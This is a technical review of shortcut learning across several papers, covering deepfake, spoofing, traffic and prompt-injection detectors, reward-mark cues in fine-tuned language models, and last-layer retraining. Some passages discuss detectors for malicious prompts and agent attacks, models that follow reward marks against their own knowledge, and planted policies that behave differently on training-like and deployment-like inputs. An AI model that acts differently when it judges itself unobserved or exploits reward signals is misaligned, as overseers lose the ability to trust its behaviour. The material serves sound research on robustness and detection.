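Deepfake detectors, which classify videos of faces as real or manipulated, often score almost perfectly on the dataset they were trained on and much worse on others. In *Implicit Identity Leakage*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose that this happens because the detectors learn whose face is shown. Swapping one person's face into a video of another produces a face that exactly matches neither person. The real and fake videos in a dataset therefore contain different apparent identities, and a detector can learn which faces appear in the real videos and which in the fake ones.

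Researchers trained five kinds of network to detect fakes in the FaceForensics++ dataset, then froze them and trained linear classifiers to identify people from the networks' features. The classifiers succeeded to varying degrees, even with people from two other datasets, although the networks had never been trained to recognise anyone.

Measuring use was harder because nobody can remove a face's identity and leave everything else unchanged. Dong and colleagues assumed that identity depends on how the parts of a face fit together. They divided each picture into a grid and split the detector's score f into two parts:

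f(whole face) − f(blank picture) = sum over cells of [f(cell alone) − f(blank picture)] + interaction

The interaction is what the cells contribute together beyond their separate contributions. With the interaction alone as the score, the five detectors had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.996 on FaceForensics++, but between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance, on Celeb-DF, which they had not been trained on.

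However, the link to identity is indirect. A lighting mismatch between the two halves of a face would also be detectable only when the detector has both halves, and it would be a legitimate sign of manipulation. The experiment shows that the detectors used combinations of regions that did not transfer to other data, and identity is one plausible reason.

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues train the detector to locate manipulated areas as well as classify the whole picture, since a small area reveals little about whose face it is. To provide examples, they paste parts of a fake face onto the picture from which it was made, so the real and fake versions look like nearly the same person. They added these steps one at a time to ordinary data augmentation, which randomly crops, blurs and compresses the pictures. For a ResNet-34 trained on FaceForensics++, the AUCs were:

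| Training | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.641 | 0.487 |
| With data augmentation | 0.997 | 0.801 | 0.625 |
| With partly swapped faces as well | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.679 |
| With locating manipulated areas as well | 0.997 | 0.912 | 0.715 |

Identities were also harder to read from the final network's features. But more than half of the improvement on both new datasets came from augmentation, which can help for many reasons. The partly swapped faces also gave the network more varied fakes to learn from. So the remedy's success doesn't prove that identity was the main problem.

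### Datasets of malicious prompts

Companies that deploy language models want to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or instructions hidden in an email that an AI agent will read. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets to test such detectors. Many of these datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. The Enron collection, for example, consists of harmless business emails, so a detector can classify them correctly just by recognising that they come from Enron.

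The detectors are linear classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. Fomin trained a similar classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

Ordinary cross-validation divides the prompts randomly into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing applies the idea behind subject-wise splits to whole datasets. It trains on all datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each dataset has served as the test set. The results for detectors built on four language models were:

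| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages obscure large differences between datasets and between models. With Llama, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and by about one point on another. When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents, the Llama detector caught 98.9% of the attacks and the smallest Qwen detector caught none, although their cross-validation scores were nearly identical.

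The average loss was still 12.5 points on a group of datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so datasets with only one kind of prompt do not account for the whole gap. Recognising the dataset is not enough to classify prompts in this group. Either the detectors also learned patterns specific to each dataset, or the held-out datasets contained kinds of attack that the others did not. Seven standard methods for making models work across different data sources changed average accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

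### Information that is present but not used

Suppose a network summarises an X-ray in two numbers, one for the cloudiness of the lungs and one for the hospital, and bases its diagnosis only on the first. A linear classifier could identify the hospital perfectly from the second number, even though changing that number would never change the diagnosis. A high recognition rate therefore shows only that a model could use the source. To show that it does, researchers have to test whether its answers change, for example when they swap a marker or change how strongly the hospital predicts the disease.

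Networks can pick up information and then discard it. Stojnić and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could identify an image's JPEG setting from the output of each of the five blocks of a ResNet-50. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy rose until the third block and then fell. In a network trained on images whose compression strongly predicted their category, it kept rising. Both networks detected the compression, but only the second was trained on data where that information was of much use for classification.

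A model's reliance on a cue can also change without a clear change in how accurately a classifier can read that cue. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, in which camera settings correlated with the subject to different degrees. Camera settings consistently interfered most with the encoders trained on the set with the strongest correlation, but how accurately a classifier could read the settings followed no clear pattern.

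Fomin tried to trace the detectors' reliance to individual features. For each sparse-autoencoder feature, he compared its weight in the full detector with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

retention = smallest value of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature that keeps its weight has a retention near 1. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama detector met this criterion. The count depends heavily on the threshold, and would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between the two kinds of test.

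He also removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Individual datasets changed much more, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on a collection of email attacks and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset evidently also carry information that helps to recognise an attack, so removing them can remove part of the task signal.

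## Does the model lose the task or stop using it?

A model that fails on clean data may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may have kept the ability but stopped using it. It may also never have learned the task, because the cue left little training signal for learning it. A low score on clean data doesn't distinguish these cases, but experiments that move the cue, remove it or retrain part of the network can help.

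### Following a mark despite knowing the answer

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. Every label was correct, but each option also carried a reward score, and "(Reward: 5)" always stood next to the right one. Their illustration is the question "What is 2+2?", with B as the correct label throughout:

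| Option | Training item | Conflict test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) 3 | (Reward: 0) | (Reward: 0) | no mark |
| (B) 4 | (Reward: 5) | (Reward: 0) | no mark |
| (C) 5 | (Reward: 0) | (Reward: 5) | no mark |

This mark, like the actors' names in film reviews, is an inserted artefact and not strictly an identity cue. It represents the quality labels and automatic ratings that a data pipeline might leave in the text, although Jia and Wu did not check how often real pipelines leave them there. The mark's coverage and reliability were both 100%.

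They repeated the training with three other words in place of "Reward": "Score", "Temperature" and the invented word "Florp". The ranges below cover all four words, and clean accuracy is the average over them:

| Model | Follows a mark on a wrong option | Same test after training without marks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.0–99.7% | 16.4% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 12.7% | 78% |
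| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7–100% | 12.3% | 72% |

The models followed the mark almost every time, but without it their accuracy was only 2 to 8 points below that of models trained on unmarked questions. A model trained with a perfect cue therefore doesn't always fail on clean data. It can do well there and still depend almost completely on the cue whenever it is present.

The "Florp" result shows that the dependence can form on a word unrelated to rewards, but the word's meaning still matters after training. When Jia and Wu replaced "Reward" in the test questions with other words, the Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" followed "Florp" on 80.7% of questions, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%.

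Very few marked questions are enough to lower accuracy on conflict questions. In one set of runs, about 61 of 6,000 training questions were marked. Accuracy on conflict questions was 49.6% for Qwen3 and 47.8% for Gemma, compared with 66.8% and 81.5% when the models were trained only on unmarked questions. Actor names had a similar effect at low coverage. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% for both models.

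### What happens to the knowledge when the mark is there

Before a model picks a letter, it gives each letter a score. Jia and Wu compared these scores on 294 questions, each with one wrong option chosen in advance. The table gives the average score of that wrong option minus the score of the right one, so a negative number favours the right answer:

| Training | Test | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
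| Without marks | No mark | −7.1 | −7.6 |
| With marks | No mark | −13.4 | −11.6 |
| With marks | Mark on the right option | −23.7 | −20.2 |
| With marks | Mark on the wrong option | +22.9 | +18.6 |

On about 80% of the questions, the same model scored the right letter highest without the mark and the wrong letter highest with it. On at least these questions, the model could find the right answer but gave a wrong one.

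The averages also suggest how much the knowledge still counts once a mark is present. Suppose the difference is the sum of a part k that favours the right option and a part m that favours the marked one. For Qwen3, this gives

−k − m = −23.7 and −k + m = 22.9

so m = 23.3 and k = 0.4. Without a mark, k was 13.4. For Gemma, k falls from 11.6 to 0.8. The mark apparently does more than outvote the model's knowledge, because the knowledge hardly affects the scores any more. The calculation would mislead if the scores simply can't go much beyond these values, and Jia and Wu did not examine how the models represent the mark internally.

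Telling the models to ignore the mark barely helped. Qwen3 still followed it on 97.0% of conflict questions and Gemma on 100%. Qwen3 got nine of 300 questions right with the instruction and four without it. Models trained on unmarked questions scored 78.0% and 86.3% with the same instruction. This experiment used one wording of the instruction and one training run per model. Including an instruction in every training example didn't help either, but those examples still rewarded the models for following the mark.

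A second tag had more influence. When "(Correct answer)" appeared next to the right option and the reward mark next to a wrong one, Qwen3 followed the reward mark only 13.8% of the time. The model may just have followed one tag over the other, so this result doesn't show that it had gone back to using its knowledge.

When every option carries "(Reward: 5)", the mark can't indicate an answer. In this test, Qwen3 scored 80.0% and Llama 74.3%, so both could still do the task without a useful mark. Gemma scored only 37.3%, although it had done as well as Qwen3 on questions without marks. A Gemma model trained without marks scored 84.3%. A model may therefore be able to do the task when the marks are removed but have trouble when they are present and uninformative. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

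### When clean accuracy falls too

The same kind of training did much more damage on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Jia and Wu turned into multiple-choice questions. They varied how often the mark stood next to the right option and put it next to a random wrong option the rest of the time. The label remained correct in every case. The ranges cover the three models:

| Reliability of the mark in training | Clean accuracy |
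|---|---|
| 50% | 81–87% |
| 90% | 67–81% |
| 95% | 62–71% |
| 98% | 53–61% |
| 100% | 32–41% |

The cue-following rate rose as clean accuracy fell, and it was close to 100% when the mark was perfectly reliable. Jia and Wu estimate that the rise was steepest around a reliability of 0.88 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen3 and 0.94 for Gemma. These values are slightly above the accuracy the models reached when the mark was unreliable, which is roughly where the formula for the best attainable score predicts a switch from the task to the cue. The agreement is loose, and the estimates are based on a handful of training runs.

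On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, raising the reliability from 50% to 100% increased Qwen3's cue-following rate from 5.3% to 94.6% but lowered its clean accuracy only from 91.0% to 86.0%, averaged over three runs.

Task difficulty could explain why mathematics was different. A language model can often answer a commonsense question straight away, while a mathematics problem usually takes several steps. Before fine-tuning, the models scored only 9% to 16% on the mathematics questions, and more than half of their outputs contained no readable answer. Fine-tuning must at least have taught them the answer format, and perhaps also how to choose an option. Models trained with a perfectly reliable mark could learn the format, but learning to solve the problems would have helped them little in training. If so, the models that scored 32% to 41% never acquired the skill that the others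 learned in fine-tuning.

Jia and Wu don't offer a causal explanation, because the two experiments also differed in the form of the mark, the training settings and the length of the inputs. They do show that the drop isn't peculiar to LoRA, the method used in the main experiments, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. When they trained all the weights of another model, Olmo-3, its clean accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 89.2% to 32.1% as reliability rose from 50% to 100%.

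### Training as selection

If a model can already behave in several ways, training may only change how often it uses each one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that make this easy to observe. A policy is a rule for responding to inputs. Their "Alice" policy answers questions that begin with "Distribution: A" and refuses those that begin with "Distribution: B", while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are the same in both sets. The tags don't point to an answer, so they are not identity cues in the strict sense.

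The researchers first trained Gemma 3 1B on equal numbers of examples from both policies. It learned to respond as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, stating the name in each response. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and rewarded correct answers to A-tagged questions only:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
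| Responds as Alice | about 50% | about 100% |
| Accuracy on A-tagged questions | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on B-tagged questions | 40% | 0% |

Training on B-tagged questions had the opposite effect. The model could still answer the questions, but it had stopped using that ability whenever the B tag appeared. With the other tag, it got 63% of them right, close to the 65% it had scored before any of this training.

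A simple model of the process explains the result. Each policy i has a strength ηᵢ and a share of the responses

wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / (sum of e^(η) over all policies)

Maximising the average reward changes each strength at the rate

wᵢ · (reward of policy i − average reward)

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a share of 0.5, and Alice gets 60% of the A-tagged questions right. Bob refuses them all, so the average reward is 0.30. Alice's strength then rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that the shares of all but the best policies shrink towards zero. Among equally good policies, the one with the largest initial share grows relative to the others. This process does not depend on what the policies do with inputs absent from training.

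In another experiment, the tags were years. Each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions moved the model to the corresponding policy each time, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. None of the three policies answered those questions, so reinforcement learning had no suitable policy to select.

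The researchers planted the policies themselves and call the set-up deliberately simple and artificial, so it can only show that such failures are possible. An earlier version of the work, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, describes the general risk as a model learning cues that distinguish training data from deployment data and changing its behaviour to match.

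One of Jia and Wu's control experiments suggests that selection may also have contributed to their results. They fine-tuned Qwen3 on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses with no marked questions. The model still followed a misleading reward mark 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.4% after training on unmarked commonsense questions. A tendency to follow such marks may therefore have existed before any marked training. Training on unmarked questions would have suppressed this tendency, while training on marked ones would have let it dominate. Jia and Wu raise this possibility, but they did not measure how often the original models follow the mark in generated answers. Selection also can't explain a model's failure to learn a new skill, which may be the problem with the mathematics questions.

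### Which layers change

A network's earlier layers compute features, and its last layer turns them into scores for the possible answers. If the features still describe the task and only the last layer has changed, the ability to do the task is intact and easy to recover. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this by training different parts of a network on different versions of the same pictures.

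One version of CIFAR-10 had a handwritten digit faded into the corner of each picture, and the digit indicated the category in an average of 127 of every 128 pictures. In the clean version, the digits were random. Each network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and was divided into six blocks, the last of which was the final layer. A ResNet-18 had an error rate of 4.3% on clean test pictures when trained on the clean version and 25.3% when trained on the other.

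The researchers then trained the first five blocks on the pictures with informative digits and, at the same time, the last layer on the clean ones. This removed 76% of the damage and brought the error down to about 9%. Across four kinds of network and three datasets, including photographs of birds and celebrities, training only the last layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the damage. Most of the damage occurs in a layer that only weights existing features, although Tsoy and Konstantinov call the damage "core feature forgetting".

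The reverse combination worked even better. When the first five blocks learned from clean pictures and only the last layer learned from pictures with the cue, almost no damage remained in the CIFAR-10 and bird experiments, though up to 17.5% remained on the celebrity photographs. The last layer can rely on a cue only if the earlier layers make the cue easy to read, and training those layers on clean data does little to produce that effect. The shortcut therefore depends on both parts of the network, which explains why the researchers could not locate it in any single block.

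The earlier blocks that pick up the cue vary with the kind of cue. The digits affected relatively early blocks, while the link between gender and hair colour in the celebrity photographs affected later ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that remedies aimed at particular layers have to suit the dataset and the network.

### Recovering the task from the last layer

Training the earlier layers on cue-rich data and then replacing only the last one is a practical remedy as well as a test. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first looked for signs that the task had survived. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They then tested it with the backgrounds present and with the birds on plain grey.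 The figures are accuracies in the worst group:

| Backgrounds that match the bird in training | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even when bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, the network recognised birds on grey about as well as one trained with unrelated backgrounds. As with the commonsense questions, removing the cue revealed an ability that the conflict examples had hidden. But here the bird still affected the network's scores when the background was present. Kirichenko and colleagues found that these scores were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

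Their method, deep feature reweighting, throws away the last layer and trains a new one on a small held-out set in which the cue no longer predicts the label. The rest of the network stays as it is. The results on four datasets were:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Celebrities | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
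| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Online comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually helps. The gains in the worst group were comparable to those of methods that retrain the whole network, which takes much more compute. But the method requires someone to know the cue and label it in the held-out set.

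Such a recovery shows that the features contain enough information for the task, but the network may not have learned them from the cue-rich data. All four networks were pretrained, and their training data included exceptions to the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from random weights on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an object that was harder to recognize in the bottom half. In the training pictures, each digit always appeared with the same class of object. On test pictures that broke this pairing, the networks scored 0%, in line with Shah and colleagues' findings. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck.

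But a control experiment makes the successes less impressive. The researchers trained networks on the top halves alone, so these networks had never processed the objects. With a new last layer, they still scored 92.5% on the other digits and 92.1% on the clothes, though only 61.4% on the vehicles. Features learned for telling 0 from 1 evidently also work for other simple shapes. A network can therefore score well after retraining because its features happen to suit the task, even if it never learned the task.

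A new last layer also can't fully separate features that mix the cue with the task. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, replaced either the vehicle or the digit in such two-part pictures and measured how much the network's output changed. The task's share of the effect is

change from replacing the vehicle / (change from replacing the vehicle + change from replacing the digit)

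averaged over pictures. It was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after retraining the last layer, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on pictures in which the digit was uninformative.

The network computes each feature at many positions in the picture, then averages over them before the last layer. Chew and Wang found that a single feature often responded to the vehicle in some places and to the digit in others, so the average combined the two. They replaced the plain average with one that learns which positions to emphasise, and retrained it together with the last layer on data without the correlation. The task's share rose to 95.2%. Nearly all the information needed for the task had survived in the earlier layers, but the averaging mixed it with the cue before it reached the last layer.

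### Learning the features before meeting the cue

One can also reverse the order by first learning the features on data without the correlation, then training only the last layer on data with it. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to diagnose heart failure. In the training data, all patients with heart failure were 63 or older and all others were younger, so age perfectly predicted the diagnosis. In the test data, age and heart failure were unrelated.

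The second AUC in the table measures how well the heart-failure score separates older patients from younger ones, so a high value indicates reliance on age:

| Earlier training | Layers trained on heart failure | AUC, heart failure | AUC, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | All | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Also two large X-ray collections | All | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Also two large X-ray collections | Last only | 0.78 | 0.77 |
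| Also pneumonia, unrelated to age | Last only | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Both the earlier training and the restriction to the last layer seem to help. When Jabbour and colleagues let more layers change, results generally got worse. The test set had only 111 patients, so the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. But the approach also beat ordinary training when the cue was sex, body mass index, race or a pacemaker. It did not remove the influence of age, since the final model's scores still tended to be higher for older patients.

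This method prevents a shortcut rather than recovering from one, because the network learns the features before it encounters the cue. It depends on a related task whose data don't contain the same correlation. To test this, Jabbour and colleagues blurred the X-rays by slightly different amounts, so that the blur predicted heart failure perfectly, and then made it predict pneumonia as well. The method kept most of its advantage when the blur was weakly linked to pneumonia. When the link was strong, the features learned from pneumonia also carried the cue, and for the two more easily detected blurs the results were almost as poor as with ordinary training.

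## Which tests expose a suspected cue before deployment?

Developers usually test for a suspected cue, such as a reviewer's name, by measuring how well it predicts the label and training a model on the cue alone. They then score the full model on versions of the same examples in which the cue is right, absent or wrong.

### Measuring the cue on its own

Reliability is easy to calculate for one name, but developers often have to compare many candidates. Programs that sort encrypted internet traffic, for example to detect malware, can't read the contents of the packets. They rely largely on the headers, which contain addresses, port numbers, timestamps and many other fields. An address reveals which computer sent a packet, so it is an identity cue if it predicts the label. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, rank the fields by their adjusted mutual information (AMI) with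 the label:

AMI = (I − E) / (max(H_field, H_label) − E)

Here I is the information that the field provides about the label, E is the expected value of I if the labels were shuffled, and each H is the entropy, which measures how varied the values are. All can be expressed in bits. Subtracting E matters because a unique serial number for each film review is enough to identify every label in the dataset, but it would work equally well after shuffling, so its AMI is zero.

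In 19 public datasets, addresses and port numbers were consistently among the highest-ranked fields. A highly ranked field isn't necessarily a shortcut, so Wang and colleagues also compared field values in traffic from the same applications on a fast network and on a slow, unreliable one. The TCP window size differed greatly between the two networks (a divergence of 2.36, where 0 means identical distributions), while packet length hardly changed (0.06).

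AMI can underrate identity cues. If 64 equally productive reviewers each write only positive or only negative reviews, their names determine every label. But the names have an entropy of 6 bits and the labels 1 bit, so in a large dataset the AMI is about 1/6, or 0.17. A field with two names that predict the label correctly 80% of the time scores higher, at 0.28. Fields are also ranked one at a time, so the ranking can miss a cue that helps only in combination with something else, as the annotator identifiers did in Geva and colleagues' question datasets.

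Training a model on the cue alone avoids the problem with many names, because its accuracy shows how well a model can do using only that cue. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) did this for spoofing detectors, which try to distinguish recordings of real people from computer-generated speech. In the standard ASVspoof 2019 dataset, real recordings tend to have longer silences at the start and end, because speech synthesisers usually produce none. The researchers trained a small network using only the length of the silence at the start of each recording.

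A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where it rejects real recordings as often as it accepts fake ones. Guessing gives 50%. The silence-only network's rate was 31.1% on the development set and 15.1% on the final test set, where three much larger networks that received the sound itself scored 5.9% to 8.3%. The test set contained more kinds of fake speech with conspicuously short silences, so developers who had checked the cue only on the development data would have underestimated it.

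If a model performs well using only the cue, a shortcut is available, but the full model may still not use it. When Müller and colleagues gave the larger networks the length of the silence as an extra input, the networks' error rates didn't improve. The researchers presume that the networks could already extract this length from the sound.

### Matched, clean and conflict versions of the same items

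Developers can test whether a model uses a name by scoring it on matched, clean and conflict versions of each held-out review. All three sets contain the same reviews, so differences in review difficulty can't explain differences in the scores.

Suppose again that the text determines the label in 60% of reviews and is uninformative in the rest, and that the names were perfectly reliable in training. The last column of the table shows the share of reviews on which the model's answer changes when we replace the right name with the wrong one.

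| Model | Matched | Clean | Conflict | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the text | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Uses only the name | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses the name if there is one, otherwise the text | 100% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses the name only when the text is unclear | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Three of these models have the same matched score, and three have the same clean score. Language models trained with reward marks on commonsense questions came close to the pattern in the third row. The changed answers are more informative than the cue-following rate alone, because a model that uses only the text still gives the answer associated with the name on 20% of conflict reviews through ordinary errors.

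A fourth version, with a name unrelated to the label in training, is a useful control. If the model's answers change as much with that name as with the suspected ones, it may just be reacting to any name.

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (2023), carried out much of this test on ASVspoof recordings. They altered every training recording of one class, real or fake, then tested the detector with the same class altered and with the other class altered. The table gives equal error rates for the simplest of their three detectors, a statistical model with no neural network. That detector's error rate was 7.9% when they altered nothing.

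| Alteration | Same class altered in the test | Other class altered in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.0% | 97.9–100.0% |
| White noise | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Coarser encoding of the sound | 0.4% | 78.8–82.0% |
| Pauses replaced with digital silence | 0.6–2.4% | 81.7–90.5% |
| Changed loudness | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% |

With compression or noise as the cue, the detector went from making almost no errors to getting almost every recording wrong. Loudness had little effect, probably because the researchers set it at random for each recording, so it didn't clearly separate the two classes. They didn't test the detectors trained with a cue on unaltered recordings, so the results don't show whether these detectors could still do the task without the cue.

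Shim and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much a cue changes a detector's score. In their model, the average scores of real and fake recordings differ by d + 2β when the cue matches and by d − 2β when it is reversed, where d is the effect of the class and β is the effect of the cue. For MP3 compression, d was 0.29 and β was 0.51, so reversing the cue changes the difference from 1.31 to −0.74. For loudness, β was only 0.002. These estimates are rough, since the regression for MP3 compression left 78% of the variation in scores unexplained.

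*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) extends the regression to properties that nobody inserted, such as the amount of background noise in each recording. Developers can use this when they can't edit the cue, though the cue may then appear to affect the score because both depend on something else. They can instead test for reliance on a patient's identity by shuffling diagnoses between patients, and for reliance on the source dataset by leaving out one dataset at a time.

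### How many conflict items are enough?

If a model follows a cue on a share q of items, the probability that n independent conflict items all miss it is

(1 − q)^n

If a model follows the cue on 5% of items, the probability that it never does so in a 60-item test is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So if none of the 60 items shows cue-following, developers can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. They need about 300 items to have the same chance of detecting a rate of 1%.

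Ordinary mistakes make cue-following harder to detect. If the model gets 20% of clean items wrong, it would have missed a fifth of the items on which it follows the cue anyway. Following the cue on 5% of items then changes only 4% of all items from right to wrong, and the probability of seeing no such change in 60 items rises to 8.6%. The test needs 74 items to bring that probability back below 5%.

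The test would be much less sensitive if the clean and conflict sets contained different reviews. The error rate in this example rises by 4 points, from 20% to 24%, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 7.6 points between two sets of 60 reviews.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. Sixty recordings of three people may provide little more evidence than three recordings if the model treats each person consistently.

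Very small conflict sets are especially risky when developers use them to choose between models. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, most datasets had only two validation examples in each group where the cue failed. Validation scores overestimated performance on the test data, and for the more complex cues, the settings with the best scores were sometimes the wrong ones. A model guessing randomly between two answers gets both examples right a quarter of the time. Among 20 such models guessing independently, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one gets both right.

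### Removing a cue without damaging the input

Names are easy to delete, but removing other cues can change an input in ways that matter for different reasons. Müller and colleagues cut the silences from the start and end of ASVspoof recordings and measured the equal error rate of an LSTM, a type of network for sequences:

| Training recordings | Test recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
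| With silence | With silence | 7.4% |
| With silence | Trimmed | 35.3% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 27.3% |

The length of the silence may explain only part of the rise in error rate from 7.4% to 35.3%. The network had never encountered a trimmed recording, so it may have done badly partly because the input was unfamiliar. A network trained on trimmed recordings doesn't have that problem. Its error rate was 8 points lower but still far above 7.4%, which supports the conclusion that much of the original performance came from the silences.

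The silences may also contain some legitimate evidence of whether speech is real. Real silence has faint background and microphone noise that a synthesiser may not imitate perfectly, so Müller and colleagues object only to the uneven lengths. Trimming the silences removes both the uneven lengths and the noise.

Cutting a recording can create a new cue if the cut is recognisable. *Complex-valued neural networks for voice anti-spoofing* (2023) removed the silence cue and also took a precaution to keep the presence or position of the cut from becoming another shortcut.

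Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, added silence instead. They put four seconds of it in front of either the fake recordings or all of them, and measured a detection cost that combines both kinds of error. They report relative changes:

(cost after the change − cost before) / cost before

For a detector trained without trimming, the relative increase was more than 60. For one whose training included random trimming, it was close to zero or negative. Converting these figures into approximate costs gives a different impression:

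| Training | Unaltered | Silence before fakes | Silence before all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trimming | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| With trimming and other alterations | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The first detector clearly depended on the silence, but its detection cost on unaltered recordings was so low that any serious deterioration would look enormous in relative terms. The second detector was no better than the first when silence preceded the fakes. Its training added echoes, noise and compression as well as trimming, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trimming. The four-second silence was also much longer than the silences in the training data.

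Rubio and colleagues also removed all frequencies below 2 kHz, which made every detector they tested perform much worse, including those trained with trimming. They attribute this to the loss of genuine evidence of synthesis, which is plausible because much of the speech signal is in that range. A large drop in performance after an edit is therefore good evidence of a shortcut only if the edit leaves the task signal intact.

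Tests on network traffic can remove identity cues more selectively. A packet's absolute timestamp can identify a connection, while the difference between two timestamps gives the time between packets, which may be useful for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the absolute values in some fields with differences. They replaced addresses and ports with either zeros or random values. Zeros reduced the accuracy of NetMamba, a pretrained model, by an average of 3.9 percentage points over six datasets, and random values reduced it by 5.5 points.

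Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the larger drop is a side effect of the method, because random values add noise. Trying several replacements gives a better idea of how much of the drop comes from the cue itself. Whether the drop is a problem depends on how the model will be used. The name of the server a device contacts may be a valid way to recognise an app, but malware can easily change it.

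Developers can sometimes test a suspected cue by removing it from one class and adding it to the other. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) examines the inaudible watermarks that speech synthesisers add by default, which are identity cues in the strict sense because they reveal what produced the recording. Detectors trained on watermarked fakes and unmarked human speech learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a fake. Removing the watermark let fakes escape detection, and adding it to real speech made the detectors classify that speech as fake. According to the paper's summary, retraining with watermarks on both classes removed the shortcut.

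A voice is harder to edit because deleting it from a recording would also delete the speech. Synthesisers often produce speech with a characteristic voice, and *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026) presents evidence that detectors may learn to recognise these voices.

### Testing with part of the input

If a model still does well after researchers remove the words a person would need, the remaining words must contain some other clue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* using MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The paid workers who wrote the second sentences often used words like "not" and "never" for contradictions. A simple classifier given only the second sentence is right 54.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

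The researchers removed all the nouns from both sentences. "The museum never closed" becomes "The never closed", which makes little sense but still hints at a contradiction. To compare models with different starting points, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one retained:

R = 100 · (score after removal − chance) / (score before removal − chance)

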